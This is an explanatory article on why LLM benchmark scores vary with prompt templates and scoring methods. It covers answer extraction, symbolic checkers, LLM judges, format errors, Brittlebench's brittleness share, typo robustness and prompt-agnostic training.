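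Probability ranking ignores the reply and compares only the probabilities of the four letters as the next token after "Answer:". This model's reply starts with "Adding", so that word might have a probability of 0.95, while A has 0.004, B has 0.003, and C and D have 0.001 each. The rule picks A and marks the model wrong, even though the model was unlikely to start its reply with any of the four letters.

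Real models show the same mismatch. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored four instruction-tuned models on MMLU, first by the probability of the first token and then by the written answer. Mistral-7B scored about 53% either way. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by probability, the lowest of the four, and 50.8% by written answer, the second highest. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scoring is also more sensitive to prompt format than scoring the written answer.

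Pattern extraction searches the reply for set phrases. The standard program for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, looks first for "answer is" and then for "Answer:", each followed by a letter. The reply about the tank has neither. *ABCD* (2026) adds a search for the text of each option. This also fails, because the reply has "0.5" where the option has "1/2". A program with only these patterns finds no answer and marks the reply wrong.

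Patterns can also extract the wrong value. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available script for multilingual arithmetic that takes the last number after a fixed phrase and treats every full stop as a decimal point. The script would read the German "12.500", which means twelve thousand five hundred, as 12.5.

Symbolic checking, which evaluators use for mathematics, has three steps:

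1. Extract the final answer, here 0.5, from the box.
2. Convert it and the reference answer, 1/2, into mathematical objects.
3. Test whether the two are equal, for instance by subtracting one from the other.

A symbolic checker can mark a reply right if the difference between it and the reference answer is zero, but each step of this check can fail. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put it in a box. When a model split a correct list of ten integers between two boxes, one symbolic checker accepted the answer and another rejected it.

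An LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. It would almost certainly accept a reply of 0.5 as option B. Some evaluators use the language model only to extract the answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-4o-mini finds the chosen letter in the reply, and the program compares it with the answer key.

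### Unreadable answers and failed matches

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much pattern-based scoring underestimates models. They ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and asked each to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They compared the pattern-based scores with verdicts from a large language model, which matched those of human markers 97.5% of the time.

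The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three large models lost in each of two ways. In some replies, the program found no answer. In others, it found an answer but failed to match it to the reference, as when a model writes "B. Heart" and the answer key has only "B".

| Model | Type of question | No answer found | Failed match | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 | 30.4 |
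| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Finding answers in a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 | 28.7 |

Even when most of a model's answers are readable, its score may not be fair. Gemma-3 followed the requested format almost perfectly on the passage questions, but its answers were often too wordy to match the reference.

These losses distort comparisons because they differ so much between models. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma-3-27B lost nothing, while Qwen-3-32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) found a similar reversal on MMLU. Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B under pattern extraction, but both an LLM judge and human markers scored Qwen higher.

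Better checking of mathematical answers has also changed scores and rankings. Until 2025, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, accepted an answer to its mathematics problems only inside the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", which models had to learn from five solved examples. Its checker also failed to recognize 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal, or "k = 1" and "1". According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), a new checker raised the average score of 3,751 models by 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, mainly because the old checker could not read boxed answers, and the list of the 20 best models in mathematics changed substantially.

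Symbolic checkers can disagree about the same answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic marking, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used checkers. Given the same set of mathematically equivalent answers, the strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%.

### The case that scoring causes most prompt sensitivity

If a new template changes how models phrase their answers, and the scoring rule misses correct answers as a result, then some reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it does. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four of the tested models were small open ones, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini,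 GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash itself.

The largest contrast was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. With probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 (chance level) to 0.90 depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 with probability scoring and 0.005 with the judge.

The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, which can't be right. If the highest and lowest of 12 scores are 0.17 apart, the standard deviation is at least 0.035, even if the other ten scores lie exactly halfway between them. The correct figure is probably 0.017, which would fit.

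Using the judge also made rankings more consistent across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. Probability scoring was possible only for the four open models, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns of figures.

| Benchmark | Probabilities, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
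| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On ARC-Challenge, the judge removed nearly all of the instability. On GPQA Diamond, the order of the four open models still changed a good deal, since a single swap between neighbors in a ranking of four would lower the correlation only to 0.8. The correlations for all seven models are high partly because the three added models are stronger and rarely trade places with the weaker ones.

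Hua and colleagues found that replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge. Three students also marked 600 replies from each benchmark, and the judge's marks closely matched theirs on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. The effect also appeared in the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, where using the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.56.

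The judge may not be the only reason the variation fell, because switching from probabilities to a judge also means scoring a full written reply instead of the next token. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a phrase such as "I have chosen option" before the letter. A model that follows this instruction will give a low probability to a bare letter at the start of its reply, so ranking those probabilities gives the evaluator little information. Extracting letters from the written replies might have removed much of the variation without any judge. Hua and colleagues did not test this on the multiple-choice benchmarks. On MATH, however, where the conventional method was symbolic checking of written answers, rankings were about as steady with that method as with the judge (0.96 for both).

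The results therefore make a strong case against using probability scoring to test instruction-tuned models across varied templates. They are less relevant to studies that already scored written answers. Models may also really be sensitive to punctuation, which the 12 templates did not vary separately. Su and colleagues' delimiter experiments and most of the FormatSpread results used probabilities, so scoring with a judge might shrink those spreads too, but this study doesn't show by how much.

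### Steady averages can hide changed answers

The students' marks also show how often changing the template changed whether a reply was correct. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions the model got right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
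| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues describe these rates as high and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is fair for SimpleQA, but on GPQA, the correctness of Gemma-2's answers changed with the template for 24 of the 50 questions. Changes in both directions can cancel out in the average, as with the paraphrased questions about tissue slides.

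Like Thakur and colleagues' count of problems solved in every wording, the 52% makes the model look less stable than it usually is. The researchers also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, which was 0.67 for the 12 templates on GPQA. With only two possible results, right and wrong, this means that an average pair of templates disagreed on at most 16% of the questions:

*disagreement = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p) ≤ (1 − 0.67) × 0.5 ≈ 0.16*

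Here *p* is the share of correct answers, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the disagreement that chance alone would produce, which can't exceed 0.5.

Two prompts can produce nearly the same score even when the model gets different questions right. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K with no examples in the prompt and with eight. The model got 91 questions wrong both times, 92 wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them. The two scores differ by one question, but adding the examples changed whether the model was right on 183 questions, or 14%.

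The changes in Hua and colleagues' data aren't a scoring problem, because the students could read the replies and still found different results.

### A requested format that the scorer could not read

Some templates tell the model exactly how to write its answer. A model can then lose marks by ignoring the instruction, even if it knows the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured this with five templates, which the paper calls wrappers:

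- a plain request for the final answer only
- a request for JSON, a data format that programs can read, with a single "answer" field and no other markup
- a list of named fields, including "answer:"
- the same kind of list between markers for the beginning and end of the answer
- a request for reasoning, followed by a line starting with "answer:"

Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times with each of five templates, for a total of 140,000 replies. Mehta recorded accuracy and parseability, the share of replies from which the program could extract an answer. The table shows the spread of each measure across the templates, averaged over the benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

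| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

With the JSON template, Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its replies with a code fence, three backticks that mark the start of a block of code. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Guessing would have scored far higher, since some of the benchmarks have two possible answers. The result shows that Phi-4 did not follow the ban on extra markup, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could answer the questions. The same model scored 93.4% on GSM8K in Thakur and colleagues' study.

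Qwen-2.5-72B gave readable answers with every template, and its accuracy varied by only 0.024. It is by far the largest of the four models, so its consistency may come from its size, its training or both.

Mehta fits a regression in which accuracy depends on parseability, with separate adjustments for the model, the benchmark and the template. An increase of 10 points in parseability goes with an increase of 8.2 points in accuracy. But a strong relationship is built into the scoring, because unreadable replies count as wrong:

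*accuracy = parseability × accuracy among readable replies*

If a model gets about 80% of its readable answers right, ten more readable replies per hundred will add about eight correct answers. The regression confirms that unreadable replies account for much of the variation in these scores, but it can't show how often a template changed the answer itself.

The study also limited every reply to 24 tokens, or roughly 18 English words. That is enough for a letter or a short JSON object, and probably for one inside a code fence, so the limit is unlikely to explain Phi-4's result. But when a template asks for reasoning first, a model that writes two sentences of reasoning could reach the limit before "answer:", and the program would count its reply as unreadable. This did not always happen, since the reasoning template still gave the best accuracy for some combinations of model and benchmark.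 Part of the measured spread may still come from the limit, and repeating the study with several hundred tokens per reply would show how much.

### How a scoring error favored few-shot prompts

A scoring error can also make solved examples look more useful than they are. Cheng and colleagues told models to reason step by step and put the final answer in `\boxed{}`. On GSM8K, two common evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, ignored the box and took the last number in the reply. In one case, a model correctly put 6 in the box but mentioned 12 afterward, so the program recorded 12 as the answer.

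With this rule, few-shot prompts scored higher than zero-shot prompts. After the researchers changed the program to read the box, zero-shot prompts scored highest. At first they corrected only the zero-shot results, which would make the comparison unfair. They then applied the corrected rule to every prompt in a larger set of tests that used several methods of choosing examples. For recent, capable models such as the larger Qwen2.5 models, few-shot prompts still did no better than zero-shot prompts in most cases, and often did worse. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2%, or about three questions.

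To test what the examples contributed under the old rule, the researchers replaced parts of them with "xxx". Examples that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still raised the score. When the researchers replaced that phrase too, the score returned to the zero-shot level. The examples had mostly taught the models to end with the answer, where the program would find it. This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that examples convey format more than which answers are right.

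The result does not apply to Llama-2-7B, the original Qwen-7B or the small Llama-3.2-1B, which still gained substantially from examples under the corrected rule. Those models did learn something useful from the examples about solving the problems. A study comparing an old model with a new one under the original rule would have mixed this real benefit with the scoring error.

### Judges are sensitive to their own prompts

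An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts can depend on wording as well. Zhang (2026) tested this in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* using HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Six models responded to the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response was harmful. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm.

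The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same DeepSeek V3 responses harmful, depending on the prompt it was given. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 points. Half of the prompts used a different method, asking the judge to assess each claim separately. But rewording a prompt without changing the method still moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points.

Changing the judge prompt affected the models' rankings less than their harmful rates. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two prompts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so two judge prompts typically gave a different order for no more than one pair. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate with all 12 prompts, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often switched order.

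Most of the instability came from the 100 copyright items, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between judge prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all. Copyright items make up a quarter of the benchmark, so this variation alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. People can often disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the judge seems to have reached different verdicts on such cases under different prompts. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the study does not establish which prompt is best.

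Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, cover more judges and separate the effect of wording from random variation. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction, and also repeated the same wording. The cost of rewording is

*ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats*

When Llama-3-8B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating every time the prompt was repeated, but only 66.8% of the time when the prompt was reworded. Its cost was therefore 0.668 − 1.000 = −0.332. The averages across judges were smaller:

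| Judge's task | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | −0.057 |
| Choosing the response people preferred | −0.045 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | −0.034 |

More than half of the drop for coherence came from the five-point scale. The drop shrank to −0.074 when the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low. A judge whose ratings vary across identical prompts can also look less sensitive than it is, because its agreement is already low and has little room to fall. The averages therefore leave out results where agreement between repeats was below 0.90.

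Bellibatlu and colleagues present their study partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, since using a judge to mark answers could shift the prompt sensitivity to the judge. This objection only partly succeeds. Hua and colleagues used one judge prompt per benchmark, with minor differences between benchmarks, so an unusually strict prompt would have applied to all 12 templates. It could have raised or lowered the scores, but it would not easily make unstable scores look stable. Their judge also had a reference answer. Checking whether "0.5" matches "1/2" requires much less interpretation than deciding whether a paraphrased song is harmful, and neither of the two judge studies tested that easier task.

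A more serious worry is that a lenient judge makes real differences look smaller. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the average score from an imperfect marker:

*measured score = f + (1 − f − n) × true score*

where *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts and *n* is the share of right answers it rejects. They cite one LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of MATH problems. Suppose a model's true score is 80% with one template and 60% with another. This judge would report about 74% and 64%, halving the gap from 20 points to 10. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so it would report about 72% and 54%, which keeps most of the gap.

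The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for both templates. Rule-based checkers often break this assumption, because they reject more correct answers when a template leads the model to write them in an unfamiliar form, which creates a gap where there was none. A judge with high error rates can hide a real gap even when those rates are the same for both templates. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed with the students almost perfectly on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so it can't have hidden much of a gap there. Agreement was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.67, on NarrativeQA, which asks for short free-form answers about stories.

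### Should a format error count as a wrong answer?

One reasonable argument for marking unreadable answers wrong is that people often use language models inside other software, where a program that expects JSON may fail if the JSON is wrapped in a code fence. A model that doesn't follow clear instructions is less useful for that purpose, even if its answers are correct.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not distort scores for knowledge, mathematics or reading. For example, putting the right letter in bold type does not show that a model knows less anatomy. *EuroLLM-22B* takes a similar view and would leave formatting to benchmarks designed for it, such as IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

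Whether a model should lose the mark also depends on the instructions it was given. On GSM8K, models put their answers in a box as instructed, but the scoring program searched for them elsewhere, so the error was entirely the evaluator's. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, models could infer the required sentence only from the examples, so failing to copy "I hope it is correct" is very weak evidence of poor mathematics, or even of poor instruction following. Phi-4, however, was explicitly told to add no markup to its JSON and usually added some, which a benchmark of instruction following should count as a failure.

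Even then, 0.7% is a poor predictor of how Phi-4 would perform inside other software. Developers can restrict a model to tokens that keep its output valid (constrained decoding) or remove the code fence with a line of code. Mehta did not test either fix.

Reporting the share of parseable replies alongside accuracy would reveal the problem, but dividing accuracy by that share does not solve it. Only 2.8% of Phi-4's JSON replies were parseable. About a quarter of those were correct (0.7/2.8), but they are too unusual to represent the other 97%. To measure how often the model was right overall, an evaluator would have to re-score the unparseable replies by hand or with a judge checked against human markers.

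## How much of a model's variation comes from the prompt

A model may miss a question because it is too hard or because of how the prompt presents it, and a single benchmark run cannot show which. Romanou and colleagues at Meta built Brittlebench to separate the two causes by asking each question with many equivalent prompts. Its main measure is the brittleness share, the fraction of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from changing the prompt.

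To calculate it, count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Let *pᵢ* be the share of prompts under which the model gets question *i* right, and let *p* be the average of *pᵢ* over all questions. The variance of all these ones and zeros is *p*(1 − *p*), which splits exactly into two parts:

*p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)*

The variance between questions reflects difficulty. It is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is the variance within questions. A question adds nothing to it if the result is the same under every prompt, and adds the maximum of 0.25 if the model is right half the time. The brittleness share compares this variance with the total:

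*brittleness share = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / p(1 − p)*

### A large share can mean a small effect

Here are two invented benchmarks of 100 questions each. On both, the prompt affects ten questions, which the model gets right half the time.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Variance within questions | Total variance | Brittleness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.0475 | 53% |
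| Benchmark 2 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.2475 | 10% |

The prompt matters equally on both benchmarks, but its share of the variance is five times as large on the first, because a model that is nearly always right has little variance overall. Saturated benchmarks, on which models get almost everything right, can therefore look brittle. Benchmarks that are far too hard can look brittle too, because if a model guesses among four options on every question, no question is reliably easier than another and the prompt's share is close to 100%.

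Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but less on ARC and three other benchmarks. They suggest this is because MMLU and GPQA are saturated. But ARC's school science questions are also easy for recent models, so saturation is probably not the whole explanation. Weaker models may also be guessing on much of GPQA.

The share is nearly the same as one minus Fleiss' kappa, so Hua and colleagues' kappa of 0.67 for Gemma-2 on GPQA corresponds to a share of about 30%. As with kappa, multiplying the share by 2*p*(1 − *p*) gives the fraction of questions on which two randomly chosen prompts give different results. This fraction is 5% for both invented benchmarks.

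### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with 15 kinds of change to the prompt in four groups:

- word-level changes, which include typos, missing small words, split or merged words, and extra spaces
- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text
- added text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
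- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the worst change in each group. The scores are averages over the six benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
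| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The brittleness share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 66% with the original prompts, a share of half means that two prompts give different results on about 22% of questions. For Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 79%, a share of a quarter means that they give different results on about 8%.

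Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each prompt change, and the order differed in 63% of cases. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.63, for line breaks around a zero-shot prompt, to 0.97, for split words in a few-shot prompt.

### Noise in single runs

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. A model that chooses at random among likely words can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it gets a question right half the time under every prompt, the prompt has no effect, but the question still adds 0.25 to the variance within questions. They therefore describe their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. They reduced the problem for Claude Opus 4.5 by having it always choose its most probable word, but results from commercial services can still vary with this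 setting.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeated reasoning tests many times, which gives some idea of how large rerun noise could be. Differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variance, but about a quarter remained unexplained after accounting for the benchmark, system, question and run. That quarter would include the effect of questions a system gets right on one run and wrong on the next. The commercial models' brittleness share starts at about the same level, so much of it could be rerun noise, but the models and tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from the other.

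Repeating each Brittlebench prompt several times would show how much of the variation comes from the prompt's wording and how much from randomness in the model's output. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses repeated answers to separate this randomness from differences between questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also separates out the variance due to prompt wording, as Brittlebench needs to do.

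Noise also exaggerates the drops in the table, because they are based on worst-case scores. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the worst of six scores will be about 0.6 points too low on average, and the worst of three about 0.4. That could account for Claude Opus 4.5's entire loss from paraphrasing, but not for its 6.49-point loss from extra spaces.

Every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. Even adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1 from that change. Such a uniform loss might come from a difference between the runs rather than from the prompts.

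### Typos are not formatting

Brittlebench's default typo setting can misspell half the words in a prompt. An evaluator might have to choose between a colon and a dash, but would never choose to add that many typos. The losses from typos are therefore better evidence of how a model copes with careless users than of how comparable two published scores are.

Neither of the two commercial models lost as much as 2 points from padding, which is the closest thing in Brittlebench to a formatting choice. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.5 points higher with extra spaces at both ends of the text and 1.0 points higher with line breaks. Its large losses came from damage to the text itself.

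Some of the word-level changes are not harmless. On HumanEval, where models write short programs, they cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Some of the changes split words, and the model often copied the split words into its code, as in `return numbe r`, so the programs did not run.

The biggest padding losses may also reflect the scoring rule, which accepted only a letter inside a pair of answer tags. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9% in the zero-shot test and from 33.1% to 10.7% in the few-shot test. Guessing would score between 20% and 25%, and the model probably didn't choose wrong options consistently enough to score 10.7% across six benchmarks. Many of its replies may have lacked the tags.

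### What counts as a changed ranking

The 63% figure includes any change in the ranking of six models, even if only one of their 15 pairs reverses. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making prompt changes, cites it as the rate at which two models trade places, which would be a much stronger result.

Most of the few-shot rank correlations are above 0.9, close to the 0.94 that results when two neighboring models swap places, so a typical prompt change swapped one or two neighboring pairs. The zero-shot correlations are mostly between 0.80 and 0.89, which corresponds to two or three such swaps. Line breaks changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.63, slightly lower than the 0.66 that would result if the top model fell to fourth place.

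On a small benchmark, a prompt change can reorder models even when it has no consistent effect on accuracy. If the change reverses the result on 40 of 400 questions, and each is equally likely to go from right to wrong or wrong to right, a model's score will typically move by about 1.6 points (√40/400). That is enough to reorder two models with close scores.

Larger changes to the setup can alter rankings much more. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine open models with up to 14 billion parameters under four conditions: answering directly, answering after solved examples, and reasoning step by step with and without randomness in the output. The accuracy rankings had an average correlation of only 0.49. The prompts are not equivalent, however, since only some let the model work through the problem.

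### Does sensitivity shrink with size?

Larger models in the same family usually lose less when the prompt changes, but the improvement depends on the type of change. Llama-3.1's worst loss from padding halved between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, while its worst loss from word-level changes fell only from 9.4 to 7.1 points. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typos changed 16.0% of a model's decisions at 0.8 billion parameters and 8.0% at 4 billion.

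Training can matter as much as size. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models recognize what a user is asking for. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text in one of the benchmarks, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of the same size. Among the models that did reasonably well on clean text, converting it to lower case caused no measurable loss, and removing punctuation had little effect. Size also didn't reliably predict sensitivity in Su and colleagues' comparison of delimiters, though the largest model varied least in Mehta's test of answer formats.

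### Have the newest models outgrown it?

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first asked for the answer, the second assigned an expert persona and a method for eliminating options, and the third demanded only a letter. In that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, Ku showed statistically that scores under the three prompts were equivalent to within 2 percentage points.

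These models scored so close to the maximum that a better prompt could barely have raised their scores, although a worse one could still have lowered them. Ku could not establish equivalence for two small models that scored around 60%, but their scores also varied by no more than 1.5 points between prompts. One of them had seemed very sensitive to the prompt on a separate test of 77 questions, where its score rose from 53.2% to 70.1%. That difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set.

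Two studies of models' judgments and priorities also found that paraphrasing had little effect. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Ten dilemmas are too few to rule out that rewording changes, say, one verdict in five. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 paraphrased prompts that asked which of two things to deal with first. It found no statistically reliable shift in four models' overall priorities, though individual answers may still have changed.

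The evidence on typos suggests the opposite. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words in four benchmarks. They tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, with reasoning off and set to high.

| GPT-5.4 | Original text | Neighboring key pressed | Two letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

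Typos lowered accuracy both with and without reasoning, but the drop was larger with reasoning. The researchers tested this model on only about 100 questions per benchmark, so part of that difference could be chance. Filler words such as "um", which lengthen a prompt without misspelling any words, had almost no effect on the open models in the same study.

These losses overstate how sensitive the models are to form, because some of the typos changed the question. In GSM8K, one of the benchmarks, swapping two digits in an arithmetic problem can turn 48 into 84. The typo then changes the correct answer, and a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit. In the open models, swapping characters turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when the swap was in a number and 33% of the time when it was not, so ordinary misspellings also caused many errors.

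Less severe damage causes smaller losses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text, and keyboard typos lowered their scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points at the highest setting.

### Does reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 answer with and without chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to write out its reasoning first. They used the original questions and three word-level changes: typos, missing small words and extra spaces.

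| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | Changed | Drop | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | 35% |
| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | 34% |

Reasoning reduced the accuracy drop from the altered prompts by 0.41 points, which is statistically significant but tiny. It made the model more accurate overall, but showed no benefit when measured by errors, because the altered prompts still increased the model's mistakes by about a third.

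The accuracies are much higher here than the 79% in the main results, and the drops are smaller. This analysis left out questions where the program could not extract an answer. It also pooled all the questions, so large benchmarks such as MMLU had more weight.

The researchers suggest that reasoning protects a model from an altered prompt only if the alteration does not also make the reasoning worse. GPT-5 rated the written reasoning 2 to 3 points lower, out of 100, on altered prompts, and higher ratings were associated with more correct answers. But GPT-5 was given the correct answer when rating, so it may have marked down reasoning that led to a different answer, even though it was instructed not to.

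*From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning improved most results but helped unevenly when the researchers altered the questions.

In these results, the strongest models seem to have become steady under ordinary changes of wording and layout, at least on short questions that they mostly get right. They still lose accuracy when the text is damaged, and reasoning does not reliably prevent this. A better test of whether they are steady under ordinary changes would vary only the layout, use questions that a 2026 model often gets wrong, let the model reason fully, and run every prompt several times.

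### Training a model to ignore the template

Developers can also try to reduce sensitivity during training by showing a model the same examples in several templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compares several ways of doing this. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, two with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, and tested them on 11 other datasets, each with 5 to 15 templates.

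The thesis starts from a conflict between templates. Each training step calculates an adjustment to each of the model's parameters, called the gradient, to make the correct answer more probable. The gradient depends on the template, and ordinary training averages the gradients across templates. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, however, at least two templates gave opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters, and averaging canceled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

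Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients differently:

1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values from all templates and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with the same sign as the total.

Suppose four templates give one parameter the values 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.05. Ordinary averaging gives about 0.19. If 0.05 is small enough to drop, the other three add up to 0.7. Because that sum is positive, Prompt-TIES also drops the negative value and averages 0.6 and 0.5 to get 0.55. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops 20% of the values at random instead of the smallest ones.

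On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variance within questions. Brittlebench measures the same kind of variance, but Sadrieh scored each written answer by how closely it matched the reference and left out questions that the model failed under every template. The Qwen model also became more accurate than with any other method, while the Llama model lost some accuracy.

Making a model's answers more consistent did not always make them correct. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

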